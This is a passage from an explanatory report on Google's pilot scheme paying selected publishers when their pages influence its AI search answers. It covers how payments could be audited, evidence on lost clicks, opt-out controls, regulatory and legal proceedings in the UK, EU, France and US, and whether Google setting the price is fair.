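The simplest check is arithmetic. Google would have to show a participant:

- earnings for each page and each product
- the number of answers that qualified
- the average influence of the page on those answers
- the price that applied at the time, and any weighting for views or advertising revenue.

Suppose a page qualified in 3,000 answers, with an average influence of 40%, and Google paid 1 cent for full influence with no other weighting. The page should have earned $12. If the panel showed $7, the participant could ask about the $5 difference, whereas at present it can only say that the total seems low.

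Correct arithmetic wouldn't prove that Google had measured influence correctly. To check that, an outside auditor would need a sample of actual answers, the pages the model received before writing each one, and the score Google gave each page. The auditor could then run a leave-one-out test several times, to allow for chance differences in wording, and see whether the results matched the scores.

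Google would need to save this material when it generates the answer, because an auditor who asked the same question three months later might get a newer model and different pages.

The auditor's sample has to come from all the answers for which Google retrieved the participant's pages, including those that earned nothing. If Google supplied only the answers it had paid for, the auditor could find overpayments and wrong amounts, but not contributions that Google had missed completely. If an auditor checked 400 answers chosen at random from the full set and found that Google had wrongly paid nothing for 20, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. A small site might have only 50 answers to sample in a month, so the auditor could check them all.

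A log of which pages Google retrieved would be easier to provide, but publishers could check less with it. The sourdough blogger and the owner of the bread recipe would each learn only that the model had received their page.

Most plausible reasons for secrecy apply less strongly to a confidential audit. An accounting firm or a university team could examine users' questions and Google's scoring method under a confidentiality agreement, then publish only the error rates. Participants would have to trust the auditor, and Google would have to let the auditor choose the sample. Google could provide earnings by page much sooner than an audit, since it presumably already records them that way.

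## Does the pilot answer publishers' and regulators' complaints?

The pilot only partly answers publishers' and regulators' complaints. Google now pays some publishers for influencing its AI answers, which is one thing publishers have asked for. But the reported payments look far too small to make up for lost visits, and publishers have no say over the price.

Publishers object to Google using their pages to write its AI answers. Readers who find what they need in an answer have less reason to visit those pages, so publishers lose advertising money and possible subscribers. Publishers could refuse to let Google use their pages, but they depend on Google for much of their audience. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in the UK, according to the country's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

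Before June 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay in Google Search but keep its articles out of AI Overviews had to use an older setting called "nosnippet", which also removes the preview text from a page's ordinary search result. Digiday's *The Rundown* cites a 2019 warning from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, that showing only titles, web addresses and thumbnail images would cut clicks by 45%.

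### Do AI answers cost publishers visits?

AI summaries probably reduce clicks to publishers' sites, though outsiders can't say exactly by how many. The Pew Research Center examined the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

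Pew observed people's normal searches and didn't switch the summaries on and off at random. Google tends to show summaries for full questions, and some of those searches might have led to few clicks even without them. So the summaries may not have caused the whole gap.

Summaries also appeared on only 18% of searches at the time. Even if they caused the entire gap, the average click rate across all searches would have fallen from 15% to about 13.7%, a loss of roughly one click in 12. The loss could be larger now that Google shows AI answers to many more people.

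More recently, the Association of Online Publishers, a UK trade body, found that Google referrals to eight major British publishing groups fell 7.1% in one quarter, Abu-Fadel reports. The association projected that traffic would halve by the third quarter of 2027 at that pace, but a single quarter is little data to base a forecast on. The figure also doesn't separate the effect of AI answers from other causes, such as a quieter news period or a change in Google's rankings.

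Google replies that it still sends websites an enormous amount of traffic. Erickson's figure of "billions of clicks" a day is compatible with a large fall, for example from ten billion to eight billion. Google's better argument is that people search more often with AI features. If the number of searches rose by 10% while clicks per search fell by one in 12, total clicks would rise slightly. Individual publishers could still lose a lot of traffic, because the extra clicks might go to other sites.

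Google also said in 2024 that links placed within AI Overviews sent more traffic to websites than its earlier design with links at the bottom. Google was comparing two versions of AI Overviews, so we can't tell from this how many clicks publishers would get without them.

The pilot's payments are small compared with losses on this scale. If a site gets half its advertising revenue from visitors who arrive through Google, a 7.1% fall in those visits would cost it about 3.6% of its advertising revenue. Several small and midsize participants reportedly receive payments equal to 0.1% of their advertising revenue. At that rate, the site would lose about 35 times what Google paid it. The highest-paid participants may do much better, and AI answers may have caused only some of the fall.

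### What Google has said about paying

In October 2024, Google began widely showing ads in AI Overviews to American users of its mobile app. Someone who asked how to get a grass stain out of jeans might see instructions followed by ads for Tide and OxiClean. A Google spokesperson said the company would not share the ad revenue with the publishers it cited (Heinzl, 2024, *Google begins wide rollout of ads in AI overview search results*).

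Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, later told UK lawmakers that the company was willing to pay for access to content such as archives and data feeds. It would not pay to train AI on freely available web pages, because it regards training as statistical analysis rather than copying, Digiday reports.

Google also believes copyright might apply to an AI answer that names or links to a source, but not to one that does neither. Carter gave no clear answer on whether publishers could leave AI Overviews and still benefit from search.

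Google's language changed in June 2026. Erickson's post described a test with websites whose content "meaningfully contributes" to AI answers through grounding, and Google used nearly the same words in a policy paper on AI regulation in the US. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Google also argued in the policy paper that training on public web data should remain legal. Google described deals for specialised, non-public content there as "most likely to be sustainable". It therefore still seemed more confident about paying for access to non-public content than about paying for the open web.

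The main change is that Google now pays for ordinary public pages it could already use. Under the help document's rules, a page can apparently earn money even from an answer that doesn't link to it. Google had told lawmakers that copyright doesn't apply to such answers, so it seems to be paying without accepting that it has to.

Google's position on training hasn't changed. The 2024 statement about advertising revenue may also still be literally true, because Google hasn't said whether the pilot's payments depend on that revenue, and a citation alone doesn't earn a publisher anything.

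### How can a publisher leave Google's AI answers?

A publisher that wants to opt out completely needs both the Search Console switch and Google-Extended. Google began rolling out the switch worldwide at the end of August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026). Opting out also removes the site's links from Google's AI features in Search and Discover. Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank the site in ordinary results. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* notes that the site's pages may still help Google's systems understand the language of searches and web pages.

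Google-Extended, which covers training and the Gemini app, works through robots.txt, a file in which a site gives instructions to crawlers.

Google hasn't publicly explained how these controls affect the pilot. The table below is an inference from what each control blocks, using an invented participant that earns $300 a month from AI Overviews and AI Mode and $100 from the Gemini app:

| Controls the participant uses | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini app | Likely total |
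|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $300 | $100 | $400 |
| Search Console switch | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Google-Extended | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A real participant couldn't easily predict these amounts, because it apparently doesn't see its earnings for each product. The pilot's terms might also require participants to leave both controls alone.

A participant that objects only to training can opt out with Google-Extended, but doing so would also end its earnings from the Gemini app. Publishers asked the CMA to make Google let them refuse training without refusing grounding. Google objected that they could then "free-ride" by accepting grounding, which brings them traffic, while refusing the training that makes the AI products possible. The CMA sided with Google on this point in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), because it had seen no evidence that its concerns required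 the separation.

Refusing training might slightly raise a participant's earnings from Search over time. If future models haven't learned a fact from the participant's pages, those pages may have more influence when Google retrieves them. This is speculative, and it wouldn't work for facts the models could learn from another site.

Opting out of AI search also doesn't bring back the readers a site has lost. Google can still write an AI answer from other sites' pages and show it at the top of the results. A recipe site that opts out would lose any visits from AI links, and people could still read a competitor's recipe in the AI Overview. If thousands of recipe sites left together, Google's answers might get noticeably worse, but each site has a reason to wait for the others to leave first.

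More precise controls could reduce what publishers lose by leaving AI answers. A newspaper might keep its event listings in those answers while withholding its investigations, which other sites can't easily replace. The UK is requiring Google to allow this kind of choice.

### What regulators and courts are considering

The current proceedings deal with two separate questions: whether publishers can refuse to let Google use their content in its AI, and whether Google should pay for the content it does use.

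**The UK.** The CMA's publisher conduct requirement is mostly about consent. The regulator imposed it on 3 June 2026, and most of it took effect six months later, on 3 December. According to the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must:

- let publishers withhold their content from AI training and grounding
- explain how it uses their content, and give them detailed figures on how users engage with it in AI search features
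- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately
- not penalise publishers in ordinary search results for opting out.

The rules apply to AI answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from grounding in AI search.

None of these duties requires Google to pay. The CMA expects that publishers who can refuse will negotiate from a better position. Several respondents to its consultation doubted this, because AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to refuse. Some asked the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA had planned such work but didn't press ahead with it, according to *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* by the law firm Macfarlanes. The CMA has promised to monitor whether publishers can get fair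 payment and to bring forward further measures "if needed".

The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of publishers' content for AI since December 2025. Abu-Fadel reports that it is examining both compensation and whether publishers can refuse AI use without losing access to Search. In July, the Commission asked publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). If almost no publishers are willing to use the opt-out, the Commission will have reason to doubt that it gives them a real choice.

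The investigation was still open at the end of October, when five French publishing groups sent the Commission a new complaint. They objected that Google gives publishers no "transparency or effective control" over features that may replace visits to their sites. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The Commission could order binding changes or fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

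In August, a French press association also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*.

**The United States.** Penske Media, which owns *Variety* and *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in 2025, alleging that AI Overviews use its journalism while reducing its traffic and revenue. Google disputes the claims. Penske also argued in the suit that Google makes publishers accept AI use as a condition of appearing in search, and that Google would otherwise have to pay for their work. Google was defending AI Overviews in court in January 2026, but it isn't clear what stage the case had reached by December.

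| Proceeding | Latest known stage | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK conduct requirement | Mostly in force since 3 December 2026 | Yes | Not required, but the CMA may return to it |
| European Commission investigation | Open at the end of October 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Request to France's competition authority | Made by August 2026 | Not the main request | Yes |
| Penske's lawsuit | Google was contesting it in January 2026 | Yes | Yes |

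The pilot doesn't address complaints about consent, because a publisher that declines the money stays in Google's AI answers unless it also opts out. It is more relevant to complaints about payment, but it pays only the roughly 100 publishers Google picked, which are a tiny part of the web.

### Is the pilot a "legal fig leaf"?

Davies and Guaglione report that critics see the pilot as "a legal fig leaf" more than a meaningful payout. These critics think Google makes token payments so it can tell regulators and judges that it pays for content. Google describes the pilot as an early test of how best to reward high-quality content, in addition to the traffic it already sends to websites.

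The timing of Google's other concessions gives the critics some support. Google announced the Search Console switch on the same day that the CMA ordered it to offer an opt-out. The CMA also expected Google to show publishers their clicks from AI search features. *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google had no such change to announce on 2 November. Google began showing the clicks on 1 December, two days before the UK deadline.

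Google's early public references to the pilot also appeared in policy documents. If Google had mainly wanted to attract publishers, it might have announced the pilot on its blog for website owners. The pilot could also help Google with the CMA, which plans to look at deals between Google and publishers as possible evidence that Google has more reason to pay them.

On the other hand, Google ran the pilot for months without telling the public. A scheme meant mainly for show would presumably have been more visible, though Google could have described it to regulators in private. Google also didn't need a system for measuring contributions to make a token gesture. It could have paid a few well-known newspapers a flat fee and issued a press release.

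The pilot could weaken Google's legal position. Google tells participants that they earn money when their content "contributes significantly", but during the CMA's consultation it argued against a draft guideline that referred to content making a "significant contribution" to an AI answer. Google said such content was inherently difficult to identify, and that the rule might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and technically challenging, and removed it.

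A rough estimate may be good enough for a monthly payment to 100 publishers, while a legal duty would apply to every answer Google shows in the UK, so Google isn't necessarily contradicting itself. But it will find it harder to argue that nobody can measure a page's contribution when it already pays publishers based on estimates of that contribution.

The pilot looks like a genuine experiment that is also politically useful to Google. If Google expects regulators to demand payment, it has good reason to find out what a payment system would cost before somebody else designs one. The smallest payments could fairly be called a "fig leaf" if Google uses them to argue that it has dealt with the complaint, but the term fits less well for a publisher earning more than $1 million a year.

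### Is it fair for Google to set the price?

Google decides whether a page contributed, how much the contribution was worth and how much of the calculation the publisher can see. The publisher can only accept the result or leave the pilot. Sellers usually set fixed prices, but here Google, the buyer, sets the price and can keep using the content if the publisher refuses.

Suppose Google offers a site $200 a month, and the site earns another $1,500 a month from people who click its links in AI answers. If the site refuses the offer, it loses the $200 and Google keeps using its pages. If it also opts out of AI search, it loses $1,700 a month. The site might think $2,000 a month is fair, but it has no good way to get that much.

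Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, made a similar point to Digiday before the new switch existed. He said Google had kept its opt-outs unclear to exploit its "monopoly position in search" and effectively stop publishers from blocking it. The switch makes it much clearer how to opt out, but it doesn't reduce publishers' dependence on Google.

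Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' group, argues that Google's willingness to pay should not matter. She calls payment for training "a question of legality, not preference". If courts agreed with her about training and applied the same reasoning to grounding, publishers could negotiate over a right they already held, instead of getting whatever Google chooses to offer, as they do under the pilot.

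The case for the pilot is strongest for small sites, which are unlikely ever to get a negotiated deal. Under the pilot, the owner of a website about repairing old sewing machines could earn something for work that Google would otherwise use for free. Even $30 a month might cover the site's running costs. A standard offer could therefore be fairer to such sites than individual negotiation, even at a low price.

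That is a good argument for standard terms, but not for secret ones. Google also sets the terms of AdSense, its service for placing ads on other people's websites, and small publishers have used it for years. But Google publishes the share of revenue that AdSense publishers keep, and a publisher that dislikes the terms can show another company's ads instead.

Small sites could also keep the convenience of a standard offer and have a trade body negotiate the price. It could bargain for thousands of sites at once, which would make a threat to leave more credible. Some large publishers have already begun to organise through SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for licensing news to AI companies and includes the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the BBC. The owner of the sewing machine site would need a similar group that accepted very small members, and competition law might limit the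 group's ability to agree prices or organise a boycott.
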